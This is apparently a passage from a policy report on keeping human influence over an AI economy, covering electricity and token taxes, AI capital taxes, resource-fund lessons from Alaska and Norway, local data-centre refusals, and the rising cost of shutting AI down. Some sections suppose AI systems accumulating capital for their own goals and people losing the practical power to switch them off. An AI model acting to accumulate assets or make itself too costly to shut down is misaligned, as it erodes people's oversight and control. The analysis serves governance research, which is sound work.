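An electricity charge reaches AI companies more directly. In the earlier example of a grid shortage, new electricity cost $80 per MWh and AI companies would pay $200, which left $120 of scarcity rent. A fixed fee would be hard to set because officials rarely know how much companies would pay. A fee of $20 per MWh would leave most of the rent with the companies, while a fee of $150 would drive them away. Auctioning connection rights would make the companies reveal what the power is worth to them. The US government has raised more than $200 billion by auctioning radio spectrum.

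The following estimate of what such a charge could pay each person is based on four assumptions: US data centres use 765 TWh in 2030 (the high forecast from the previous section), the charge does not reduce their demand, it also applies to power from their own generators, and 340 million people share the revenue equally.

| Charge per MWh | Yearly revenue | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
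| $20 | $15.3 billion | $45 |
| $120, the whole scarcity rent | $91.8 billion | $270 |
| $8,900 | $6.8 trillion | $20,000 |

The bottom row shows the charge needed to replace a modest income. It is more than 40 times what the companies were willing to pay for electricity, so they would leave. A power charge at today's scale can help with a heating bill but cannot support people who have lost their jobs.

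The scarcity rent might also disappear once the grid caught up with demand. A government could prepare for that by saving the money in an investment fund. If it added the $15.3 billion every year for 20 years and earned 5% above inflation, the fund would hold about $506 billion. It could then pay out 4% a year, or $60 per person, even if the charge no longer raised anything.

Payments are much larger where few people share them. A charge of $20 per megawatt-hour on a 1 GW data centre would raise $175 million a year, or $3,500 for each resident of a county of 50,000. That would give the county a strong reason to accept the data centre. Workers elsewhere would get nothing from the charge, although the AI running there could replace them just as easily.

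### Taxing AI capital at the rate of human impatience

Korinek and Lockwood expect the best kind of tax to change as AI advances. They favour consumption taxes while people still do most of the consuming, because these taxes reach people who live on profits as well as those who live on wages. But if AI systems owned the capital and spent the income on their own expansion, consumption taxes would miss that income, and the government would have to tax the capital itself.

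Korinek and Lockwood work out the best rate in a deliberately simple model. An AI entity owns all the capital, $K$. Each year the capital grows, the AI spends part of it on goals of its own, and a multiple $G$ of the original capital remains. The government takes a constant share $\tau$ of this and gives it to people:

$$\text{people's consumption} = \tau\,G K_t \qquad\qquad K_{t+1} = (1-\tau)\,G K_t$$

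A higher tax gives people more this year but leaves less capital to grow. People value consumption by its logarithm, so every doubling adds the same benefit. They also multiply each future year's benefit by a discount factor, $\beta$, for every year they have to wait. Adding up all the years, the part of their welfare that depends on the tax is

$$\frac{\ln \tau}{1-\beta} + \frac{\beta \ln(1-\tau)}{(1-\beta)^2}$$

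This is largest when $\tau = 1 - \beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.96, people value a benefit next year about 4% less than the same benefit today, and the best tax rate is about 4%. The growth multiple $G$ does not appear in this formula, so the best rate does not depend on the AI's productivity or its goals.

A 4% tax on capital applies to the whole stock, not just the yearly profit, so if the capital grows by 20% before tax, the government takes about 24% of the growth. Under another common assumption about how people weigh present and future consumption, the best rate rises to about 11%, which takes 63% of the growth. The higher rate pays people more at first, but after about 14 years the lower rate pays more each year because it has left more capital to grow.

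The model is useful for deciding how much to take, but it assumes that a government can still collect from an entity that owns everything. The AI in it never lobbies, hides assets or moves them to another country. Trammell and Patel think moving assets abroad would get easier. If investors earned 5% a year and put all new investment in a low-tax country, they would take around a decade to have twice as much capital there as in a high-tax one. At a return of 100%, they would take a year. Trammell and Patel still favour a steeply progressive tax on capital, and conclude that it would need international agreement.

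Buying shares avoids some of these problems. A government that bought into AI companies early would earn little if AI disappointed and a great deal if it took over the economy. Korinek and Lockwood therefore see public investment funds as a kind of insurance. But share prices will already reflect some of the expected growth, so a government that waits for proof of it will pay much more.

### Taxing what AI produces

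Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often parts of words, and AI companies commonly charge by the token. *Position*, a 2026 proposal for a token tax, would add a percentage to that price. At 10%, the government would collect 10 cents on each $1 of tokens a customer bought. The revenue would go to the country where the customer lives, even if the data centre were on another continent. A country that imports its AI can't collect this revenue through a land tax or a power charge.

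The token tax would cover only final consumers, as Korinek and Lockwood also recommend, because taxing businesses' use of AI would discourage production. Exempting businesses makes economic sense, but it leaves much of the AI that replaces workers untaxed. For example, an insurer that used AI to do the work of 1,000 claims handlers would pay no token tax.

Companies could also misreport their token counts. Under the proposal, cloud providers would check the counts from outside, and where that failed, the government would charge companies based on typical use for each type of model. Auditors would look inside the model only as a last resort. The outside checks do not yet work reliably, and a company running an open model on its own computers could escape them. A charge on electricity could still reach that company if its site was large, since its computers need power.

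*Position* argues for taxing tokens rather than computing operations. If a more efficient model needs half as many operations for the same answer, a tax on operations raises half as much, while the number of tokens stays the same. But the proposal's example is a tax set as a percentage of the price, so it would also raise half as much per token if competition halved the price. Only a fixed amount per token would avoid this.

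The case for new taxes partly rests on a fear that automation will bankrupt governments. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) test a milder version of this fear by modelling the European Union's 27 economies, where governments tax labour more heavily than capital. In their model, machines take over an extra 5% of the tasks in private business and 2.5% of those in public services, initially saving a fifth of the cost of each task. The economy grows by 12%. The deficit still widens by nearly 1% of total output if health care, education and other public services grow as much as people want, but it shrinks by 1.5% of output if governments hold the amount of these services fixed.

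This is a manageable problem rather than a collapse, although the model leaves out unemployment. Two of its other results matter more for disempowerment. First, when foreigners own the new machines, public finances worsen even if services stay fixed, because much of the income escapes national taxes. That strengthens the case for collecting tax where people use AI. Second, governments could more than close the gap by raising benefits only in line with prices or wages, but people on benefits would then receive a shrinking share of a growing economy, which is a small-scale form of relative disempowerment.

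### What oil has done to democracy

All of these taxes would make the state less dependent on its citizens' work, so they could add to the shifted burden described earlier. Research on oil-rich states is the best available evidence of how serious that problem is.

The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries using data from 1971 to 1997. After allowing for income and several other differences, he estimated that oil lowered the democracy score of a country as dependent on it as Nigeria or Kuwait by about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

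Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that countries with oil differ from others in ways that such a comparison can miss. Kuwait, for example, had a ruling family before it had oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed 168 countries over time, with data going back as far as 1800, and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not make a country more authoritarian. Some of their results suggested that it made countries less authoritarian.

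Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the same data do show harm from about 1980 onwards. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry and began collecting the profit themselves. If this explains the harm, a state that captures the income from AI would be taking the same step that made oil dangerous.

Dietsche (2017), in *Political economy and governance*, reviews the wider research and finds that results vary with how researchers measure dependence on resources. Botswana, Chile and Peru improved their economies and social conditions. Some of the research Dietsche describes finds more trouble where a resource needs a lot of capital and has few owners, as in large oil and mining projects, than where many small producers share it. Large data centres, like oilfields, need a lot of capital and have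 few owners.

Experiments have also produced mixed results on whether people hold governments to account more for tax money than for windfall income. In Laura Paler's experiment with 1,863 people in an Indonesian district, those encouraged to think about the taxes they paid were more willing to monitor the local government than those encouraged to think about its windfall income. But six experiments in Ghana and Uganda found that people were about as willing to act over misused oil money as over misused taxes.

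Virginia offers a small test that involves data centres directly. In 2024 the state's legislative auditors found that data centres supplied up to 31% of local revenue in places with established clusters. Loudoun County still paused new approvals. Residents turned against the industry even though their local government depended on its money, but those residents also had jobs and paid taxes.

Oil income does not reliably destroy democracy, but it seems to help rulers who already face weak opposition. A country would be wise to strengthen its courts and elections before AI income becomes large.

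### Alaska and Norway

Like Norway, Alaska was a democracy before its oil income became large. Both still are, but they have used the money very differently.

Since 1976, Alaska's constitution has required the state to save at least a quarter of its mineral royalties in the Permanent Fund. The fund invests around the world and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. It was worth $91.9 billion, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state as it grows to* (2026). The state abolished its personal income tax in 1980, and withdrawals from the fund now supply more than 60% of the state's unrestricted revenue, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska Celebrates the Permanent Fund's First 50 Years* (2026).

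Residents have less control over this money than the dividend suggests. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters opposed spending some of the fund's earnings on government. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend, and the state's supreme court later ruled that the payment depends on the legislature's yearly budget. In 2025 the governor proposed about $3,900 and lawmakers approved $1,000, the smallest dividend ever when adjusted for inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025).

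*Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) reports that the legislature again chose a $1,000 dividend for 2026, with $200 more for energy costs. The $1,000 payments cost about $600 million, roughly a sixth of the $3.8 billion that the fund sent to the state in its latest financial year. Paying out the full $3.8 billion would have given each recipient about $6,300. The difference pays for public services, and Alaskans can vote out legislators who cut the dividend, but receiving the dividend gives them no power to stop the cuts.

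Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and owns two-thirds of the largest, Equinor. It saves the income in a fund that held more than 20 trillion kroner in late 2025, or about $350,000 for every resident. Residents get no dividend, but parliament aims to spend about 3% of the fund each year through the ordinary budget. This covers roughly a quarter of government spending, and taxes on people and businesses outside the oil industry pay for most of the rest.

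Norway's arrangement looks better for preserving citizens' influence, because the government still depends on their work. An advantage of Alaska's is that everyone can see when politicians take the money. Neither arrangement has been tried in an economy where AI does most of the work. If wages disappeared, Norway could not keep its present tax system and would have to rely on its fund, much as Alaska does.

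### Whether owning capital would be enough

If people owned the AI economy directly, they might not need the state to share out the income. Beren Millidge disputes this in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, the essay mentioned earlier. His example is the landed aristocrats, who owned most of the capital and controlled politics but became minor players within 100 to 200 years, in many countries without a revolution.

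Millidge gives several reasons. Factories and railways replaced farmland as the most profitable kind of capital, and most of the growth went to new businesses that landowners could not easily identify or invest in. Landowners also knew too little about industry to charge factory owners the most they would have paid for a site. Even shareholders who pick the right company have limited control over its managers, who know far more about it. If the managers were AI systems that thought faster than the shareholders, this gap in knowledge would widen.

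He adds that even a small leak of wealth to AI systems would compound. The size of the leak matters a great deal. Suppose people start with all the capital, everyone reinvests everything, and a fraction $\lambda$ of the income from human-owned capital passes to AI systems for good. After the economy has doubled $n$ times,

$$\text{people's share of capital} = 2^{-\lambda n}$$

The share halves every two doublings if the leak is 50%, but only after 100 doublings if the leak is 1%, which is far more growth than the Earth could support. Millidge thinks established owners today receive less than half of newly created value. The rest goes to newcomers who are people, and AI systems could gain in the same way only if they could own assets or control them in practice.

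Trammell and Patel reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In the past, entrepreneurs with little money could overtake the rich because the rich needed talented people to put their capital to use. Once AI can do the entrepreneur's work, whoever owns the AI keeps the gains, so the wealthiest families could stay ahead indefinitely. On this view, the aristocrats lost their lead because they happened to live when human skill was becoming more valuable.

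People mainly disagree about whether AI systems will serve their owners. A commenter on Millidge's essay argues that if AI systems do, it would be as if the industrialists and their workers had devoted themselves to enriching the aristocracy. Others disagree about how the aristocracy fared. Many heirs of noble families are still rich, but counting only today's nobles leaves out the families that lost everything.

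Even if Trammell and Patel are right, that should not reassure most people. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. Poorer households hold much of their wealth in ordinary homes, which contribute nothing to making computers or robots. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. It is now 0.42 for US incomes and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and every kind of capital gained equally, the figure for incomes would rise to 0.75, higher than any country has recorded.

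Giving everyone shares would help only if people kept them. In the early 1990s Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and a small number of investors gained control of valuable businesses. A rule against selling would prevent this, but it would also limit owners' freedom. Claassen (2021) argues in *Property and Political Power* that property gives political power only when its owner can decide how to invest it. On this view, a citizen who can't sell her share or direct the fund it belongs to would receive an income but little political power.

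### Income, a vote and the ability to withhold

An owner may receive income from a resource, have a vote on how others use it, or be able to withhold it. Owners often have some of these without the others. Norway's fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares on average and votes at company meetings. In November 2025 it voted against a pay package worth up to $1 trillion for Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, but more than 75% of the votes were in favor. The fund could have sold its shares, but that would not have stopped Tesla's factories. A landowner, by contrast, can exclude other people and charge them for access, as the LPE Project's *Profiting from the Efforts of Others* explains.

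| Instrument | Income | A vote on use | Ability to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land value tax | Yes, up to the full rent | No | No, since the owner who pays keeps the land |
| Power charge or auction | Yes, while power is scarce | Only if the rights carry conditions | Only if the rights expire |
| Public fund with a dividend | Yes | At company meetings, usually as a small shareholder | No |
| Public site or power station on a short lease | Yes | Yes, if residents or their representatives decide | Yes, while the tenant has no good alternative |
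| Tax on AI capital | Yes | No | No |
| Token tax | Yes | No | No |

The measures that could raise the most money, such as a tax on AI capital, give people no direct control over AI. A government could threaten to raise the rate, but a company that paid the tax in full would have done all that the law required. Similarly, Alaska's power over the oil industry comes from owning much of the land where companies drill and deciding whether to lease it, not from its Permanent Fund, which only pays out money.

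Keeping the ability to withhold resources also costs money. Suppose a town owns a site, and an AI company offers $60 million a year for a 30-year lease but only $40 million a year for a 10-year one, because it might have to abandon an expensive building when the shorter lease ends. Residents who choose the shorter lease give up $20 million a year to keep the right to refuse renewal after 10 years. In a town of 20,000, that is $1,000 per resident each year, as much as an Alaskan's dividend.

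## Judging who would hold these powers, and whether they could still use them

A shorter lease is worth the lower rent only if the town can still refuse to renew it in ten years. By then, the rent may pay for the town's schools, its hospital may depend on the computers in the building, and a higher government may have removed the town's veto. The AI with the most influence over residents may also run elsewhere, on very little electricity.

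### When the state depends on the companies it controls

Resource governance needs a government that is willing to use its powers. Kulveit and colleagues warn that governments could come to rely on AI for revenue, advice and administration. Their paper does not discuss electricity and land regulators, but the same pressures would apply to them.

Dependence on revenue is the easiest kind to measure. If data centres supply a share $s$ of a government's revenue and then leave, keeping spending the same requires everyone else's taxes to rise by

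$$\frac{s}{1-s}$$

If a council loses data centre revenue that made up 10% of its total, it has to raise other taxes by 11% to replace it. At 31%, the highest local share that Virginia's auditors found, the rise is 45%, and at 60% it is 150%. A council could probably survive an 11% rise but not a 150% one, although its legal powers would be the same in both cases. Loudoun County's pause in approving new data centres is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because the county kept the revenue from the existing ones.

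Dependence on advice is harder to see. Suppose an electricity regulator is deciding whether to renew a data centre's connection, and its staff use an AI system to forecast demand and draft the decision. If the data centre's owner also supplies that system, the regulator is taking advice from a party to the case. Using a competitor's system only partly solves this, because every AI company gains when regulators treat data centres generously.

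Governments regulate industries they depend on, such as banks, which they need for credit and payments. But in 2008 several governments rescued large banks because letting them fail would have done too much economic damage. A government in that position can still fine a company or change the terms it operates under, but it can't credibly threaten to close it.

*Position*, the token-tax proposal, concludes that governments should pass token taxes before they lose the incentive. The same reasoning applies to leases and connection rules. But an early law binds a later government only in the parts that are hard to repeal. For example, Alaska's constitution protects the money in its oil fund but not the residents' dividend, and politicians cut the dividend.

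### Where refused data centres go

American voters are still using their power over data center sites. They supported tighter controls in 46 of 47 local measures in November and earlier in 2026, according to Greenwood's *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (2026).

The effect on construction has been much smaller. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* describes an October 2026 audit by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Developers planned about 21 GW in areas with local moratoria, and the audit found that the moratoria would probably delay only 2.3 GW of it. Most of them missed the site, the permit or the timing of the projects they were supposed to stop. SemiAnalysis expects 38 GW to open across the country in 2027. (The 2.3 GW leaves out the state pause in Texas.)

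This could change in 2027. After the November elections, Stock and Thornton (2026) reported in *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity Is in States Wanting* that about 40% of planned US data center capacity is in states that want a pause. Kump (2026), in *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?*, traces the figure to promises by newly elected governors. In Texas alone, a moratorium promised by governor-elect Gina Hinojosa could affect up to 88.4 GW. Developers would never have built all of that, since many apply in several places for one project. But companies would find it much harder to avoid several large states than a single county.

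Higher levels of government can also take the decision away from local people. In May 2026 the planning commission of Boulder City, Nevada, voted 6 to 1 against moving forward with a data centre on city land. In June the US Bureau of Land Management approved the project on 88.5 acres of federal land nearby. The developer then withdrew its request to the city, according to Sheehan's *Boulder City Data Center Fight Shifts To Federal Land* (2026). The bureau is considering at least 35 data-centre applications in six western states. The Nevada project is not yet secure, because an appeals board ruling has since exposed it to legal and environmental scrutiny, according to KGTV's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026).

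*West Virginia Code §5B-2-21b* (2025) bars counties and cities from applying zoning, noise, lighting or building-inspection rules to any data centre that the state's commerce secretary has certified. The owners still pay local taxes and service fees. Local people can therefore get income from a data centre without being able to vote on it or refuse it.

A higher government can use the same authority to restrain data centres, as New York did with its state pause. Central control also stops counties from undercutting one another. A policy should therefore be judged by whether the people affected can remove the officials who hold the power, not by whether those officials are local or national. It matters equally whether the officials have reasons for approval that residents do not share.

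Some places want the data centres. Louisiana rewrote zoning rules and passed a sales tax exemption to attract a Meta campus costing more than $50 billion to Richland Parish, where nearly a quarter of residents live in poverty. Kump reports that the industry considers this fair because the investment goes where people welcome it. Residents may well be better off. But the parish's choice also affects workers in other states whom the AI may replace, and they had no say in it.

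#### Moving abroad

Distance does little to protect those workers, because AI services can be supplied from far away. Light in optical fibre covers 5,000 km in about 25 milliseconds, so the round trip to a data centre at that distance adds only about a twentieth of a second. That delay matters for trading shares or steering a robot, but not for deciding a benefit claim.

A country that drives its data centres abroad can no longer cut off their electricity, and may still depend on their services. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* warns that foreign governments or companies could then influence the country by threatening to withhold AI. It also dismisses countries that provide land and electricity while foreign firms keep the chips and models as renting out low-value infrastructure. For resource governance, though, that role is valuable because the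 host can withhold electricity from AI that other countries use.

Agreements between countries may take that ability away. In February 2025 France and the United Arab Emirates signed a framework that included a 1 GW data centre in France for the Emirates. Just Security recommends that such arrangements guarantee continuity and clear rights of access. A guarantee of continuity is in effect a promise not to cut the power. It makes sense for a customer that fears coercion, but it also prevents the host from using its electricity supply to restrain AI.

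### The growing cost of switching off

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people may keep the legal power to stop an AI system but depend on it so much that stopping it would be very damaging. The potential damage can grow much faster than the use of AI, because as AI does more of the work, people also become less able to take that work back.

Suppose a country's hospitals, payment systems and government offices provide services worth $2 billion a day. The figures here are invented, but the same multiplication works with real ones.

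| | Share of work that AI does | Share of that work staff could take back | Loss from a day without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 5% | 90% | $10 million |
| Year 5 | 40% | 50% | $400 million |
| Year 10 | 90% | 5% | $1,710 million |

AI's share of the work rises 18-fold in this example, and the loss from switching it off rises 171-fold. The real loss could be higher, because a hospital that still has doctors may not be able to order medicine if the payment system has stopped.

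South Korea has already experienced this without advanced AI. In September 2025, a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon shut down more than 600 online services, including mobile identity cards and post-office banking. Many were still unavailable two weeks later. Officials also lost years of work files because one storage system had no outside backup. After an outage like this, a government would think hard before deliberately cutting a data centre's power.

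Separate circuits would let officials shut down some computers while leaving others running. If hospitals, payments and benefits accounted for 70% of the loss in year 10, and ran on computers with their own power supply, officials could switch off everything else at a loss of $513 million a day. Separate wiring would not be enough, because a hospital in one city may send its questions to an AI model in another. The hospital would also need its own copy of the model on the protected computers, or a contract with a second supplier.

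Human fallback reduces the loss from whatever officials switch off. If staff could still take back half of AI's work in year 10, the daily loss would be $900 million without separate circuits and $270 million with them, which is less than in year 5. But keeping enough trained staff would be expensive, and at every budget review officials would see that cutting them would save money.

Regular drills would show whether the fallback still works. US hospitals have to test their emergency generators every month, because a generator left unused for years may not start. A benefits office could turn off its AI for one day each quarter and record how many claims its staff complete and how many mistakes they make. If they did only half their normal work on those four days, the office would lose about 0.8% of its yearly output.

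Staff need to keep only some of their skills. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) proposes "governable dependence", which means relying on AI in a way that people can observe and that preserves the abilities their role still requires. Someone who must supervise or challenge an AI system needs more of the old skills than someone who only uses its output. The paper does not specify which abilities to preserve, but for resource governance the minimum would include being able to run the grid, assess a large site and treat emergencies without AI.

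Adding hiring and training to Sahoo's equation for the loss of expertise gives a rough idea of how much maintenance this might take. If training restored a tenth of the original capacity every year, an institution that delegated everything and never practised would settle at about 59% of that capacity instead of falling towards zero. If staff also used their own judgement regularly, the yearly loss would fall from 17% to 8%, and the same training could maintain full capacity. The rates are too uncertain to plan with, but the example shows why a government would want both training and practice.

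### How little electricity an AI official needs

A government could solve all these problems and still control the wrong thing. Suppose a country employs 10,000 AI officials, each of which processes 10 million tokens a day. That is generous. It comes to about 7.5 million words, which would take a person more than 60 working days to read. At an assumed 1 watt-hour (Wh) per 1,000 tokens, the officials need

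$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001\ \text{Wh}}{24\ \text{h}} \approx 4.2\ \text{MW}$$

Current estimates are mostly lower. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, put the energy at 0.1 to 2 Wh per 1,000 tokens and use 0.5 as a middle value. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) calculates 0.10 to 0.12 Wh for a model with 120 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). *Position: LLM Inference Should Be Evaluated as Energy-to-Token Production* (2026) collects measurements for models about half that size, which work out to 0.3 to 1 Wh.

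| Estimate | Wh per 1,000 tokens | Power for 10,000 AI officials |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | 1 | 4.2 MW |
| Litowitz and colleagues, middle value | 0.5 | 2.1 MW |
| Litowitz and colleagues, full range | 0.1–2 | 0.4–8.3 MW |
| *From Tokens to Watt-hours* | 0.10–0.12 | 0.4–0.5 MW |
| *Position: LLM Inference* | 0.3–1 | 1.3–4.1 MW |

The energy per token depends on the task, so no single figure is reliable. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) measured 7.46 joules per token when a small model wrote 10 tokens and 0.72 when it wrote 512. Reading the prompt takes the same energy however long the answer is, so a longer answer spreads that energy over more tokens. Cooling adds to these figures, and the largest models probably use more energy per token.

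At the middle value, the 10,000 officials use 2.1 MW. The US federal orders apply from 50 MW and the Texas law from 75 MW, so the officials would stay below both thresholds even if they needed ten times as much power. The EU's 500 kW reporting rule would probably cover them if they all ran in one building, but operators do not have to report what the computers decide.

Each AI official uses about 208 watts, so a site just below the 50 MW threshold could run almost 240,000 of them. Replacing all of the roughly 2 million civilian employees of the US federal government would take about 420 MW, less than half the power of the 1 GW data centre in the earlier example. A regulator who lowered the threshold to 2 MW would have to examine many ordinary server rooms, and could still miss AI officials running on rented computers in several cities.

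#### Whether energy limits AI use at all

Litowitz and colleagues argue that a shortage of installed hardware, not of energy, limited AI in 2024. They estimate that US AI used about 65 TWh that year, enough at their middle value to produce 44,500 tokens a day for every person in the world. Actual use was about 125 tokens per person per day.

AI had already consumed the 65 TWh, so this comparison does not show that energy was plentiful. If AI produced only 125 tokens per person per day, each token used more than 350 times as much energy as the paper estimates. Either people used far more tokens than the paper assumes, or most of the electricity went to training, idle chips and AI that does not produce text.

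Their projection for 2028 is more useful here. If AI in the US uses 326 TWh that year, the top of the forecast range, it could produce 225,000 tokens a day for every person on Earth, or about a novel each per day. Training would use some of that electricity, lowering the figure by perhaps a third. Even if a government cut the 326 TWh by nine-tenths, enough would remain to run almost 18 million AI officials.

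AI systems doing officials' work would also be among the last users priced out of electricity. Each needs about 1.8 MWh a year, which costs $365 at the shortage price of $200 per MWh. Even the charge of $8,900 per MWh that would replace a modest income for everyone would add only about $16,000 a year, less than most human officials earn. If electricity became scarce, companies would stop generating cheap video clips long before they stopped using AI to replace salaried staff. A limit on electricity could therefore shrink the AI industry while barely reducing the most important loss of human influence.

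Training the largest models is different because it takes a great deal of power in one place or in closely linked places. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected the biggest training run of 2030 to need about 5 GW. Control of electricity could therefore affect which models exist. But once a company has trained a model, it can copy the model to any suitable computer.

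### What a stopgap can buy

Limits on electricity and land fit Kulveit and colleagues' description of a stopgap, because companies can get around them by using their own generators or a site abroad. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that whether such limits succeed depends on countries coordinating against pressures that will keep growing.

The time a stopgap buys may be short. Suppose companies get ten times as much AI work from each megawatt-hour every year, in line with the recent fall in energy per task. If a government permanently cuts the electricity that AI would otherwise have used by a factor of $k$, and efficiency grows by a factor of $g$ a year, the amount of AI work falls behind by at most

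$$\text{delay in years} = \frac{\log k}{\log g}$$

If efficiency grows tenfold each year, halving the electricity delays AI by less than four months, and cutting it by 90% delays AI by one year. If efficiency only doubled each year, halving the electricity would delay AI by one year, and the 90% cut would delay it by about three.

A year could still be valuable. In that time, a legislature can pass a law, a statistics office can add questions to its surveys, and a hospital can run its first drills. People also have more bargaining power now than they would after institutions had automated most of their work. An unnecessary limit would also be the easier mistake to correct, because a government can lift it but might be unable to restore influence that people have lost.

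But delay does harm if it holds back useful medicine or cheaper services, and that harm grows as AI improves. Time also doesn't help if nobody uses it. In Sahoo's model, ordinary safeguards postpone the point of no return by only 10 to 15 years. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, so a government can't be sure how to use the extra time. The case for a stopgap is strongest when the government has listed what to finish before it ends.

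A treaty would probably take too long to be on that list. Belfield notes that the international system for nuclear energy took decades to build. In the agreements they are making now, countries also tend to promise each other access to AI rather than restraint. Just Security's model is the International Energy Agency, which industrial countries founded after the 1973 oil crisis and whose members must hold emergency oil reserves. An AI version could require each member to keep enough staff and separate computers to run essential services without foreign AI. That would suit governments that want secure access, and would also make refusing AI easier for them.

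### What chip controls and democratic reform can reach

Chips have one great advantage over electricity as a point of control, because few companies can make them, while almost any country can generate electricity. Belfield found that many steps in the supply chain for advanced AI chips have only one to three suppliers, while each of the sensitive goods covered by nuclear export rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

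Belfield proposes that governments give each advanced chip a unique identity, record its owners and check a random sample. Auditors could also send chips unannounced computing puzzles. A late answer might mean that the chip was busy with an undeclared training run. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", only countries that regulated advanced AI to an agreed standard could import the chips. Access to the chips would give countries a reason to join, which a limit on their own electricity does not.

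Chip controls would also apply to data centres that are off the grid or in another country. But they work mainly when a company buys chips, because an installed chip can run for years without the manufacturer's help. Electricity controls complement them because a data centre needs power constantly. Belfield warned that chip controls would weaken if better algorithms or training across many sites reduced the need for large concentrations of chips.

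Neither control would cover the 10,000 AI officials. They need about 2,000 chips, at roughly 1 kW per chip including the rest of the server, and the industry sells millions every year. A country has to regulate the officials' decisions directly. It could, for example, require a named person to give reasons for every refused benefit claim, however little electricity the AI uses.

Kulveit and colleagues list measures of this kind as ways to strengthen human influence. They suggest faster and more representative democratic processes, laws and AI outputs that people can understand, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests.

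| | What it can reach | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and land controls | Large sites, local costs, supplies for households | Small AI systems, services from abroad, how institutions use AI |
| Chip controls | Training of the largest models, sites abroad and off the grid | Chips already in use, small AI systems |
| Democratic reform | Decisions by public bodies, and by companies that the law covers | Pressure from foreign competitors, and voters whose views AI has shaped |

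To protect people's influence over institutions, a country that had to choose between democratic reform and control of chips, electricity or land should choose reform, because it acts directly on the decisions. But a reformed legislature would still need a way to make a powerful company obey, and control of those resources could provide one.

### Keeping the powers in human hands

No design can guarantee that people will keep these powers, but some choices would make them harder to lose, such as treating a missed deadline as a refusal for very large sites. In the planning office, staff could not finish their assessment by the deadline, and the data centre went ahead. Under that rule, the loss of expert staff would have stopped the project, and the company would have had a reason to want a well-staffed office. Councils could abuse the rule by doing nothing, so it should not cover housing or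 small businesses. If officials granted a growing share of permits because time had run out, that would be a sign that people were losing this power.

The power to refuse is also safer with more than one body. A town could control the site while a national regulator controlled the grid connection, so a company would need approval from both. This would slow projects and give each body a chance to demand favours. The law could also require a higher government to win a public vote in the legislature on each project before overriding a town, which would rule out standing exemptions like West Virginia's. Researchers could test whether local refusals still count by tracking how many refused projects open on other land nearby within three years.

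A government could limit its dependence on revenue from data centres by putting most of it into a fund, as Norway does with oil, and paying for schools and hospitals from other taxes. It should publish how much it would have to raise taxes if the companies left. If that figure went from 5% to 30% in a few years, officials would be losing the ability to say no to the companies, even if they had approved every data centre willingly.

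The people who assess sites and order shutdowns need a budget that continues even through a decade without emergencies. Sahoo proposes constitutional protection that only a supermajority can change. These staff should be able to reach a decision without AI from the companies they regulate. An outside body should test this every year by giving them an old case to decide unaided. The warning signs would be slower work, more mistakes and unfilled vacancies.

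Shutdown powers also need testing. Once a year, officials could disconnect one hall of a large data centre, including its generators, and check that the computers stay off and that hospitals elsewhere keep working. Companies will ask to postpone these tests, sometimes for good reasons. If a government starts to agree because a day without AI has become too dangerous, it has already lost most of its power to shut the computers down.
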